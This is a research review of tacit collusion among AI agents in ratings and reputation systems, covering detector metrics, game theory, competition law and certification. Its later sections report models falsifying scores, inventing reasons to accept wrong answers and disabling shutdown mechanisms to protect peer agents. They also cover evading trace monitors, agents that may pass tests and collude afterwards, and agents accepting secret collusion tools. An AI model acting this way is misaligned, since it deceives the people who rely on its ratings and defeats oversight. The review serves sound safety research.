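# Detecting tacit collusion among AI agents in ratings, votes and reputation systems

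## How AI agents rate one another and how a detector is judged

Marketplaces, forums and conferences have long used ratings to decide which strangers to trust. AI agents now give and receive some of those ratings, and a group of them can raise its members' scores by rating one another generously. When each member does this because it expects the others to do the same, without any agreement between them, the practice is tacit collusion. There may be no incriminating message to find, so a detector has to use the ratings themselves, traces such as timing and wording, or records of the agents' internal activity. Most detection tools come from earlier work on fake reviews on shopping sites, accounts that upvote each other's posts, and firms that rig bids for contracts.

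An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. An agent told to buy a translation can search a directory, compare scores, pay and leave a rating without anyone watching the individual steps. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent or an account. One operator may run a single agent or thousands.

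### Ratings, votes and reputation scores

A rating is one party's graded judgement of one thing, such as four stars for a finished job. A vote carries less information, usually just up or down. A reputation score summarises many such judgements and applies to the agent itself. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, define reputation as a group's shared evaluation of an individual based on its past behaviour, and a reputation system as the mechanism that collects, combines and spreads those evaluations.

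The simplest way to combine ratings is to average them. Suppose an agent has ratings of 3, 3, 4 and 4, an average of 3.5. Six ratings of 5 from friendly accounts raise the average to 4.4, although the agent's work is no better. A higher score can also bring more ratings, because a well-rated agent appears higher in listings and wins more work or attention. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment on human platforms in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. If agents respond in the same way, a few early votes from friendly accounts could attract enough honest votes that the friendly ones become a small part of the total.

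The benefit of a high score depends on the setting, and in service marketplaces it is the next order. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million payments that AI agents made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system for paying inside an ordinary web request. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers, and the median payment was one cent. Their rating system treats the payments themselves as ratings. ERC-8004, a public agent registry examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), instead lets clients post explicit scores for later clients to consult. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buying agent that turns a reputation score directly into a payment decision may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk.

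On social platforms for agents, such as the Reddit-style site Moltbook, a high score moves a post towards the top of the feed. In automated review, it moves a submission to the next stage. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI systems were both the lead authors and the first reviewers. The organisers built three reviewers on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These reviewers scored 253 papers from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to human experts. A single reviewer could strongly influence which papers advanced, since changing one score from 3 to 6 raises the average by a full point.

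### The rating graph

Researchers often draw such judgements as a rating graph, a network whose nodes are raters and the things they rate, with a link for each rating or vote. For example, a graph might show five raters, A to E, in a column on the left and the agents they rate in a column on the right, with a line from A to each agent it has rated, labelled with the score. The two columns hold different parties when diners rate restaurants, but among agents the right-hand column may well include A to E again, because an agent that buys data can later sell summaries.

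Suppose that A, B and C each give top marks to the other two, while D and E occasionally rate an agent and get little in return. If no agent can rate itself, six links are possible among A, B and C, and all six are present. A ring is a group of raters that favours its own members or targets, whether or not they agreed to do so. Rings tend to produce blocks like this one.

The same block of mutual praise can form without collusion. In simulations by Ren and colleagues, LLM agents that tracked one another's reputations formed tight clusters of cooperative agents and cut off those that exploited others. Reputation systems are meant to produce this result, so a cluster of mutual praise justifies only a closer look.

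Returned favours are also easy to miss in the raw data. Ramji and colleagues enter a party that both buys and sells as two separate nodes, so A's payment to B and B's payment to A appear as two unconnected lines. The exchange is visible only to someone who knows which buyer and seller nodes belong to the same party. Peer review has the same overlap of roles, because conferences recruit their authors as reviewers. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of computer science papers in which 984 of the 2,483 reviewers had written at least one of the papers.

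Sybil accounts, which pose as separate parties but share one operator, make matters worse. Manipulating a reputation makes sense when new identities are easy to create, and according to *Agent Bazaar* (2026), LLMs make this trivial. The paper studies a single LLM agent that runs many seller accounts, each with a differently worded listing for the same offer. In the cost model of Ramji and colleagues, a payment between two accounts of one operator costs only the transaction fee, because the operator keeps the money, while a payment to an outsider costs the fee and the full amount. A search for common ownership will not find rings of independent agents, because they have several operators.

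### What detectors look at and who holds the data

Statistical detectors compare raters' scores with an honest baseline, the pattern of ratings expected without collusion. They need the full record of who gave which score, which the platform holds. Graph-based detectors search the rating graph for groups with unusually many links among themselves, or for signs that accounts share an owner. The platform holds the links, and anyone can read them if they are on a public blockchain, but perhaps only the operator knows which accounts share an owner. Behavioural detectors look for accounts with similar timing, repetition and phrasing. The platform has the timestamps and public text, and the operator has the agent's own logs.

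Some monitors also read private messages or a model's internal activity. The operator usually has the messages. The model's developer can access its internal activity, as can an operator that runs an openly available model on its own machines.

An operator with something to hide may therefore control the most useful evidence. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that an agent's link to a human operator is optional on Moltbook. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that markets require each agent to have a permanent cryptographic identity, tied to its owner's verified legal identity, before it can trade. That would expose many Sybil accounts, but it would do much less against independent operators whose agents happen to favour one another.

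An honest baseline is hard to establish even with complete data, because honest raters differ. At the conference that Bianchi and colleagues ran, all three reviewers had the same instructions and read the same papers, yet the GPT-5 reviewer gave an average score of 2.30 and the Gemini reviewer 4.23. A detector that treated generous scores as a sign of collusion would have mistakenly flagged the Gemini reviewer for its tendency to score higher.

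### Hit rate, false positives and precision

Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 raters collude. A detector catches 90 of them, a hit rate of 90%. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest raters, a false-positive rate of 5%. Most of the 585 raters it flags are therefore honest, and its precision, the share of flagged raters that collude, is about 15%. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the hit rate stays the same, the detector flags about 10 honest raters and its precision rises to about 90%.

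The trouble comes from the rarity of colluders. If *p* is the share of raters that collude, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, even a modest *f* swamps the top of the fraction. The table keeps the hit rate at 90% throughout.

| Colluders among 10,000 raters | False-positive rate | Colluders found | Innocents flagged | Precision |
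|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

A platform seldom knows the figure in the first column, so it cannot tell from a detector's published error rates how far to trust the resulting list of suspects. The harm from false accusations depends on what happens to the suspects. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation in peer review can damage a researcher's reputation or get a sound paper rejected. For agent markets, Tomašev and colleagues suggest fast automatic responses to breaches of trust, such as revoking an agent's credentials and freezing the assets it has deposited. At 15% precision, most of the agents penalized this way would be innocent. A detector with that precision could still help a human investigator choose which cases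 to open first.

Many studies report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Detectors commonly give each rater a suspicion score and let the user choose the cut-off. AUROC measures how well those scores rank raters, without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest rater, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

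AUROC can reveal little about false accusations, as the worked case shows. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, the first detector ranks a random colluder above a random non-colluder 85.5% of the time and ties them 14% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.925. The stricter detector's AUROC is only slightly higher, at 0.95. Yet five in six of the first detector's suspects are innocent, compared with one in ten of the second's. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare colluders are, so it is convenient for comparing methods across datasets but a poor guide to how a detector would perform on a real platform.

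False positives become a bigger problem when a detector tests groups instead of individuals. Conference organisers have all the review scores but do not know who colludes, and *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) rules out checking every possible subset of reviewers, because the number of subsets doubles with each reviewer added. Even if only groups of three are considered, 140 reviewers can form 447,580 of them. A test that wrongly flagged one honest group in a thousand would produce nearly 450 false positives.

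### Why most studies plant their own rings

All of these measures require knowing who colluded, and that knowledge is scarce for real rings. Colluders hide, and much of what they do looks legitimate. A reviewer who asks to review a friend's paper may also be the right expert to read it, so *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats collusive intent as typically unobservable at a real conference. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020) attributes the poor record of methods for catching collusive reviewers on sites such as Amazon to a lack of labelled data, and adds that platforms restrict what outside researchers can collect.

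One way around this is to go to the black markets where people trade followers and likes, and record which accounts and videos the customers submit. This yields real cases, but only of people who used such a service. It misses agents that drift into favouring one another, because they place no orders that could be recorded.

In most studies, researchers plant an artificial ring of colluders in data they assume to be honest. Jecmen and colleagues did this with paper bids, in which reviewers name the submissions they would like to review. One of their two datasets came from a 2021 AI conference and had 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The other was partly synthetic and about four times as large. They chose a group of reviewers, added bids by its members on one another's papers, and varied the size of the group and the density of the bidding. They then ran existing fraud detectors and compared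 the output with the planted group.

Even when ten colluders all bid on each other's papers, the best detector's output overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. A list of ten names with five correct would score 33%.

Such results depend on the starting data containing no real colluders. Jecmen and colleagues expected any real colluders at the 2021 conference to have opted out of the data release. If some stayed in, the study would have counted a detector as wrong for finding them. A planted ring also behaves only in ways its designers thought of, which is why they tried so many densities instead of one strategy.

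Zhou and colleagues simulated the whole conference instead. They modelled 140 reviewers on real researchers' profiles, generated 100 papers, and had a language model play every reviewer. They paired each run containing rings of two or three colluders with a run in which everyone was honest, keeping the papers, expertise and assignment rule the same. No real conference allows this comparison. Collusive bidding more than doubled the rate at which colluders obtained the papers they wanted, and they then scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than their honest co-reviewers did. The labels are certain because the researchers told each colluding agent who was in its ring and which papers to favour. A detector that succeeds here has therefore caught agents following an explicit plan, which agents that collude tacitly do not have.

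## What tacit collusion is and what only resembles it

By studying firms that set prices, economists worked out how following an explicit plan differs from colluding without one. In a competitive market, each firm charges whatever earns it the most given its rivals' prices. All the firms would earn more if they raised prices together, but each would then be tempted to undercut the rest and take their customers. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. High prices alone are not collusion. If a government sets a minimum price above the competitive level, every firm charges more without colluding.

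Parties collude explicitly when they communicate to reach an understanding, as cartel members do when they meet to fix prices, and tacitly when they reach one by watching each other. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains that tacit collusion can arise when firms compete repeatedly and each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. The retaliation must cost the offender more than it gained by undercutting, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate.

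In ratings, the inflated score takes the place of the high price and harms the people who trust it. Agents that message each other to arrange an exchange of upvotes collude explicitly. *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) describes reports of agents on Moltbook recommending "a cartel" to one another. In the tacit version, agents A and B upvote each other, and each continues because it expects the other to punish it by withholding upvotes if it stops.

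### When mutual upvoting sustains itself

Suppose agents A and B decide in every round whether to upvote each other. An upvote gives the receiver a benefit *b* and the giver a smaller loss *c*, which might be a fee, one of a limited number of daily votes, or the harm of helping a competitor. Each agent values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. δ is low if the agent cares little about the future or is unlikely to meet the other again. Both agents start by upvoting, and if either defects by withholding its upvote, the other never upvotes it again.

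An agent that keeps upvoting earns *b* − *c* in every round. Over all rounds this is worth

(*b* − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

A defector saves *c* and still receives the other's upvote in that round, so it earns *b* once and nothing afterwards. Mutual upvoting is therefore stable when

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − δ*b*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

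With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.2. At δ = 0.5, loyalty is worth 4/0.5 = 8 and defection is worth 5, so loyalty is better. At δ = 0.1, loyalty is worth about 4.4, so defection is better. The punishment is also credible, because once neither agent expects an upvote, an agent that gives one loses *c* and gets nothing in return.

Price cartels face a harder condition. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 0.5 for two firms that sell the same product, because a firm that undercuts the other takes the whole market. The threshold rises to 0.67 with three firms, since each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. In a voting ring where every member upvotes every other, what each member gives up and what it gains grow in proportion, so the threshold stays at *c*/*b* however large the ring becomes, as long as all members learn of a defection.

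The threshold is higher if the agents compete for the same place at the top of a listing, because upvoting a rival then does more harm to the agent giving the vote. With *b* = 5, raising *c* from 1 to 4 would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. Secret voting also raises the threshold, because B may not notice a missing upvote. If B notices with probability *m*, an agent that withholds one upvote avoids the loss *c* but has probability *m* of losing future favours worth δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5 if B notices one missing upvote in four.

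### Agents without memory or lasting identities

An agent that starts every task with no memory of earlier ones cannot punish an earlier defection. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* points out that returning favours one to one requires perfect recall of the previous encounter. Without it, defection has no consequences and a self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate.

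However, the memory can be outside the agent. An operator can store notes between sessions, and a platform can display who upvoted whom. Reputation can also substitute for an agent's own memory. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* explains that concern for a good reputation can lead people to cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again. For a ring, the relevant reputation is for loyalty to other members, which a public voting record would be enough to establish. Agents without memory may therefore meet the condition on a site with public votes but not on one with secret votes.

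Easily replaced identities create a different problem for the ring. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* that operators can copy, modify or restart agents at almost no cost. A defector can then return under a new name. If the ring welcomes newcomers immediately, an agent that defects and changes its name every round earns *b* each time while loyal members earn *b* − *c*, and the ring falls apart.

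*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Suppose a newcomer must give upvotes for one round before it receives any. A defector that changes its name saves *c* in the current round and loses *b* in the next, so staying loyal is worthwhile when δ*b* ≥ *c*, which is the original condition. The defector also abandons the score on its old account, and months of good ratings are hard to copy even though the agent itself may be easy to copy.

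### How to tell whether anyone enforces the arrangement

The condition shows when mutual favouring could last, but a group that meets it may have high scores for some other reason. Pricing research has the same difficulty. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments by Fish and colleagues in which LLM agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents' written plans and price histories were both consistent with a fear of retaliation. Tran and Yu consider such evidence too weak in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), because prices also move together when firms only maximise current profit, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

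Tran and Yu test for enforcement by forcing a defection. They copy a running market, make one agent cut its price for a single period in the copy, and compare its rival's next price there with the rival's price in the original. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut charges 1.63 in the copy and stays at 1.81 in the original. A rival that maximizes only its current profit also follows a cut part of the way, so Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it goes further than that and leaves the defector no better off.

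A forced price cut revealed a difference between agents that earned identical profits. Tran and Yu trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that undercut it. When paired with a copy of itself, each version earned nearly the full cartel profit. The first version ignored the forced cut, so its prices had stayed high out of habit, without any threat of retaliation. The second matched the cut in full, although only four of nine training runs produced an agent that made a 10% cut unprofitable. Among nine LLM agents that were prompted but not trained on the pricing game, one punished a price cut.

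The method can make agents appear to punish defection when they do not. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work in which an agent that cut its price lost money and prices then recovered, although the agents' strategies contained no real punishment scheme. A conclusive test would have to try every possible defection, which researchers could do with two prices but not with fifteen. Upvotes are closer to the two-price case, because an agent either gives one or does not.

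### Five cases

Two agents that upvote each other collude tacitly if each would stop once the other did. If each would continue anyway because it judges the other's work to be good, they are not colluding, even though their voting records look the same as those of colluding agents.

Fifty accounts run by one operator are a Sybil ring. The ring may mislead buyers more than any pair of agents could, but it is not tacit collusion, because that requires separate parties with expectations about one another, and here a single party makes every decision.

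Copies of one model that upvote each other because they like the same style are not colluding, since they would also upvote a stranger who wrote in that style. Harrington describes a similar case in which petrol stations all raise their prices at about the same time because crude oil has become more expensive. Agents that follow the visible score also act alike without colluding, since each would upvote any highly rated post, whoever wrote it.

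Agents that recognise and favour their own model family are the hardest to classify. They form a ring, but it is tacit collusion only if each agent favours the others because it expects the same from them, and would stop if it learned otherwise. If an agent would favour the others whatever they did, its preference is a bias.

A platform could tell these cases apart by changing what the agents see. It could hide A's upvotes from B, so that A appears to have defected, or put a false name or model family on a post. It could also hide the running score, or reword the text while keeping its content. The table gives the results the definitions predict.

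| Case | A's upvotes hidden from B | False author or family label | Score hidden | Text reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents returning upvotes | B stops upvoting A | Upvotes follow the label | No change | No change |
| One operator, fifty accounts | No change | No change if the operator picks the posts | No change | No change |
| Copies with the same taste | No change | No change | No change | Upvotes fall |
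| Agents following the score | No change | No change | Agreement falls | No change |
| Agents favouring their family | Favour ends only if it depends on a return | Upvotes follow the label | No change | Upvotes fall if style reveals the family |

It is hard to distinguish a model that simply favours a certain style from one that uses the style to recognise models from its own family. Rewording the text reduces upvotes in both cases. Labelling the text with the wrong model family separates the two cases only if the agents rely on the label rather than the style.

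### Effects or intent

Experiments like these take effort, and a platform might reasonably ask whether it needs to know why agents favour one another. The argument for acting on effects alone has three premises:

1. A score is useful because it combines many judgements, and this helps only to the extent that the judgements are independent. If the errors of *n* ratings have an average correlation ρ with one another, their mean is only as accurate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ratings. Fifty ratings with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three.
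2. Tacit favouring removes independent information, because each upvote depends on past favours instead of the quality of the work.
3. Buyers lose the same information whether the agents agreed to exchange upvotes or fell into the habit.

If the platform aims to keep scores informative, it doesn't matter whether the agents had an agreement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue similarly about prices in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. High prices hurt consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and investigators cannot verify the reasoning of human executives either.

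However, the argument applies equally to fifty honest copies of one model. Their errors are correlated, so buyers lose information even though no agent has favoured another. A rule based on effects would punish operators for choosing a popular model. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy penalties can discourage agents from useful cooperation. Tran and Yu add that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from high prices that arise because agents misread their market.

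Defenders of the rule can reply that a platform may correct a score without punishing anyone. It could count fifty correlated ratings as roughly three, whatever the cause, and reserve suspensions and fines for agents whose favours depend on getting favours back. This would still be somewhat unfair to a good seller whose customers all use the same model, because it would get less credit, but that seller never had fifty independent opinions in its favour. The argument from effects therefore justifies giving such ratings less weight, but not penalising agents for them.

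### How competition law treats tacit collusion

Courts have mostly asked how firms came to collude. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, requires an agreement, and Harrington finds that successful cases almost always include evidence of communication. When firms reach high prices merely by recognising their shared interest, courts call it conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. Harrington concludes that collusion between autonomous pricing programs is lawful too.

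This tolerance has a practical basis. Judge Stephen Breyer considered such pricing undesirable but thought it "close to impossible" to devise an enforceable remedy, because no court can sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) examines the gaps that remain when self-learning algorithms coordinate prices without human input.

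A rating platform has an easier task than Breyer's court because it can change how much each vote counts, rather than having to order agents to forget who upvoted them. Harrington also attributes the courts' focus on communication to the difficulty of knowing what managers are thinking. Software is easier to examine in one respect, since a tester with access to an agent can copy it and test it in many situations.

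### The case for certifying agents

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer, Tosato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such testing should be compulsory. In its main experiments, two copies of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each unit cost $1 to produce, the competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was about $1.93. The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level.

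Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average and had a profit score of 0.44. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to $1.90 and lowered the profit score to 0.19, so customers paid more and the firms earned less. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 by default and zero with the same added instruction, so the failure of prompting may be a weakness of the smaller model.

The researchers then looked for collusion in the reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. They changed the small model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less collusive, which moved the profit score from 0.01 to 0.78. A judge model that read the traces put the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout. Across seven judge models, the correlation between the judged probability and the strength of the intervention was 0.025, indistinguishable from zero.

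This is good evidence that traces can look the same while behaviour changes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the intervention may have separated the model's reasoning from its actions. When Riemer and colleagues explicitly told agents to collude, one judge's average suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. A monitor that reads traces may therefore notice an agent that follows an instruction to collude but miss one that colludes without being told to. The study also treats profits above the competitive level as collusion and does not force any agent to defect, so it does not show whether the agents enforced their high prices.

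Riemer and colleagues conclude that an agent should pass a behavioural test before it makes market decisions. The test would be secret and change often. Examiners would test the agent against various opponents, including copies of itself, and judge it on its prices and profits. A certificate would apply to one fixed prompt template, and further training would void it.

Riemer and colleagues argue that monitoring after deployment is not enough, because it only works if violations leave something to observe. Critics could still object that certification is premature while models change so quickly. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that an agent may recognise the test, compete honestly during it and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests until the cheating was exposed in 2015. They suggest reading the model's internal activity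 for signs that it has recognised a test.

A certificate also covers only one agent, but whether that agent colludes depends on the other agents it interacts with. Keppo and colleagues found that two patient LLM agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one of the two was short-sighted, 36% with three patient agents, and 3% with five. The effect of remedies also varies by model. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested several forms of oversight in a pricing game. Veto power brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under every form tested.

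Certifying agents that rate one another would be even harder. In a pricing game, researchers can calculate the competitive price and measure how far an agent's price departs from it. There is no comparable formula for how many upvotes an honest agent should give its neighbours, so an examiner would first have to establish that baseline.

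## Whether AI agents favour one another when they rate

The most direct evidence that AI agents inflate one another's scores comes from tests in which a low score would get the other agent shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on routine tasks at a fictional company. In one of the two rating tasks, the model marked 20 of another agent's outputs, and the company would retire the agent if its total fell below a threshold. In the other, the model graded the agent on a year of financial results, and the lowest grade triggered a shutdown. Both tasks used material so poor that an accurate marker had to fail it.

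All eight models protected the other agent in at least some runs, by raising scores or by other means, although nobody had asked them to. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for accepting wrong answers to lift the other agent above the threshold. Since a model can also mark badly by mistake, Potter and colleagues subtract the rate in a baseline condition and count only the excess as misrepresentation.

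The researchers also varied the history between the two agents. Company files or stored notes listed a trust score for the partnership of 9.5 out of 10 if it had gone well, 5.2 if it had been mixed and 2.1 if the other agent had been uncooperative. Models protected cooperative partners most, but they also protected uncooperative ones. The rates reached 99%, but this does not measure how often models falsify scores. Kahn reports 99.7% for a different act, in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism that would have shut down a friendly agent.

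Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task instead. Haiku called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. On a rating site, a refusal like this would leave no false score for a detector to find, but it would still distort the average. If four honest raters would give 2, 2, 5 and 5, the average is 3.5, but it rises to 5 if the two who would give 2 decline to rate.

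### Models protected a human colleague about as much

An independent group repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and history. In most scenarios, protection again increased with past cooperation, but the size of the effect was less stable. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash on their unchanged set-up, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had altered the model.

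The group then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history the same. Four models protected the human and the AI about equally, with no significant difference. The models' reports reflected the change, as a separate model that read them identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

If the original result reflected solidarity among AIs, the models should have protected the AI more than the human. A simpler explanation is that they avoid seriously harming a colleague, especially a helpful one. The comparison removes the main reason to believe the models prefer AIs, but it cannot rule out a modest preference, because 50 runs on each side can miss a difference of nearly 20 percentage points when the rates are around one half.

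On a rating platform, agents that rate leniently when the rated party has a lot to lose would raise scores for human and AI sellers alike, without forming a ring. The effect of past cooperation is more troubling, because agents that often work together would then overrate each other and leave a cluster in the rating graph. Even that would fall short of tacit collusion, because the models in the tests were promised no favour in return and also protected agents that had treated them badly.

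### Ratings between models with no shared history

AI agents seem to favour one another much less when they are strangers, as they are in most ratings on a large platform. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three models to label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline gave the judges no information about the consequences of their scores. The other conditions added a short notice that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent removal of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

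On two safety benchmarks, the notices lowered the share of responses that judges called unsafe by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on subtly harmful responses, where the share that one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. That drop occurred when high scores would bring wider release, so a wish to save the other model from shutdown cannot explain it. Judges were also no more lenient under the threat of permanent removal than under the threat of retraining. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict when they know that a verdict matters. Because the baseline contained no notice, some of the shift may also be a reaction to being told that the evaluation was important.

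With nothing at stake, models can rate one another quite accurately. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer 420 questions and score each other's answers from 1 to 10, producing 55,440 scores in each of three conditions. The average score a model received from the others correlated with its accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a test with known correct answers, and at 0.87 on a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, some models' scores rose and others' fell, which is not what a general loyalty among AIs would produce. Most of the models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, but a platform can exclude self-ratings, as Margalit and colleagues did.

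### When the same agents rate each other again and again

None of these tests can show reciprocity, because no model can respond to the scores it receives. Few experiments seem to have agents rate one another over many rounds, and none discussed here directly measures how the score an agent receives changes the score it gives back. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It simulates a conference in which fifty agents, each both an author and a reviewer, submitted and reviewed papers for ten rounds, and the top 27% of papers were accepted in each round. The researchers ran 90 conferences, with agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash.

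A reviewer could always give its honest score. Depending on the condition, it could also score a rival's paper two levels lower or give an ally's paper the top score. Audits caught 1% of dishonest scores, and a reviewer who was caught could not submit papers for two rounds. In the conditions with collusion, the researchers usually placed ten of the agents in two rings of five and told them they belonged to an informal alliance.

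Ring members gave their allies the top score in 94–98% of cases on average, depending on the condition. Where both kinds of dishonesty were possible and the submission limit was fixed, DeepSeek ring members also marked down rivals' papers at 75% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 13%.

Some of this is ordinary strategy, because these ring members were told to maximise the whole ring's acceptances. Li and colleagues repeated the test with members told to count only their own papers. The gap narrowed but remained, at 39% against 12% for DeepSeek and 26% against 15% for Qwen. A simple program that maximised its own expected acceptances showed no such gap. Telling a model that it belongs to a group may therefore be enough to make it harsher on outsiders, and a detector that looks only for generous scores inside a ring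 would miss this harshness.

The members who counted only their own papers still gave allies the top score about 95% of the time. They may have expected the same in return. The instructions gave each round a 90% chance of leading to another (δ = 0.9), so returning favours could benefit them unless a boost hurt the giver nearly as much as it helped the receiver. Or they may have boosted allies out of habit or because the instructions called them allies. To find out, a researcher could make one ally give an honest score and see whether its partner stops boosting it. Li and colleagues report no such test.

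In 20 of the conferences, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies. They accepted about 20% of proposals, proposed 58% of existing ties again in the next round, and ended up with about two allies each. On average they kept 77–86% of their pacts, depending on the rules. This is closer to a ring that forms by itself, but the agents got the idea from the rules, which described alliances and listed the top score for an ally among the permitted answers.

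### Accepting a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied whether agents choose to acquire a means of colluding. In four-player games, they offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic advice that the pair would share. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

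Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. These two models changed their answers when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness. The table shows how often six of the models accepted the private channel under three descriptions, and how often they accepted an analysis tool that was open to every player.

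| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Channel, with ethical concerns raised | Fair analysis tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Most models that took the unfair tool also took the fair one, so part of the result may come from models accepting whatever a game offers. When the researchers removed the order to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always took the private channel. Only 30% of its offers of a channel led to a working one, because it mostly invited Claude, which refused.

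Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see what agents did with the tools. One game was Liar's Bar, in which players lay cards face down, claim what they are, and may challenge the previous player's claim. When the colluding pair had a private channel, its rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and its score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of the 1,869 private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other, and about 80% revealed the sender's cards.

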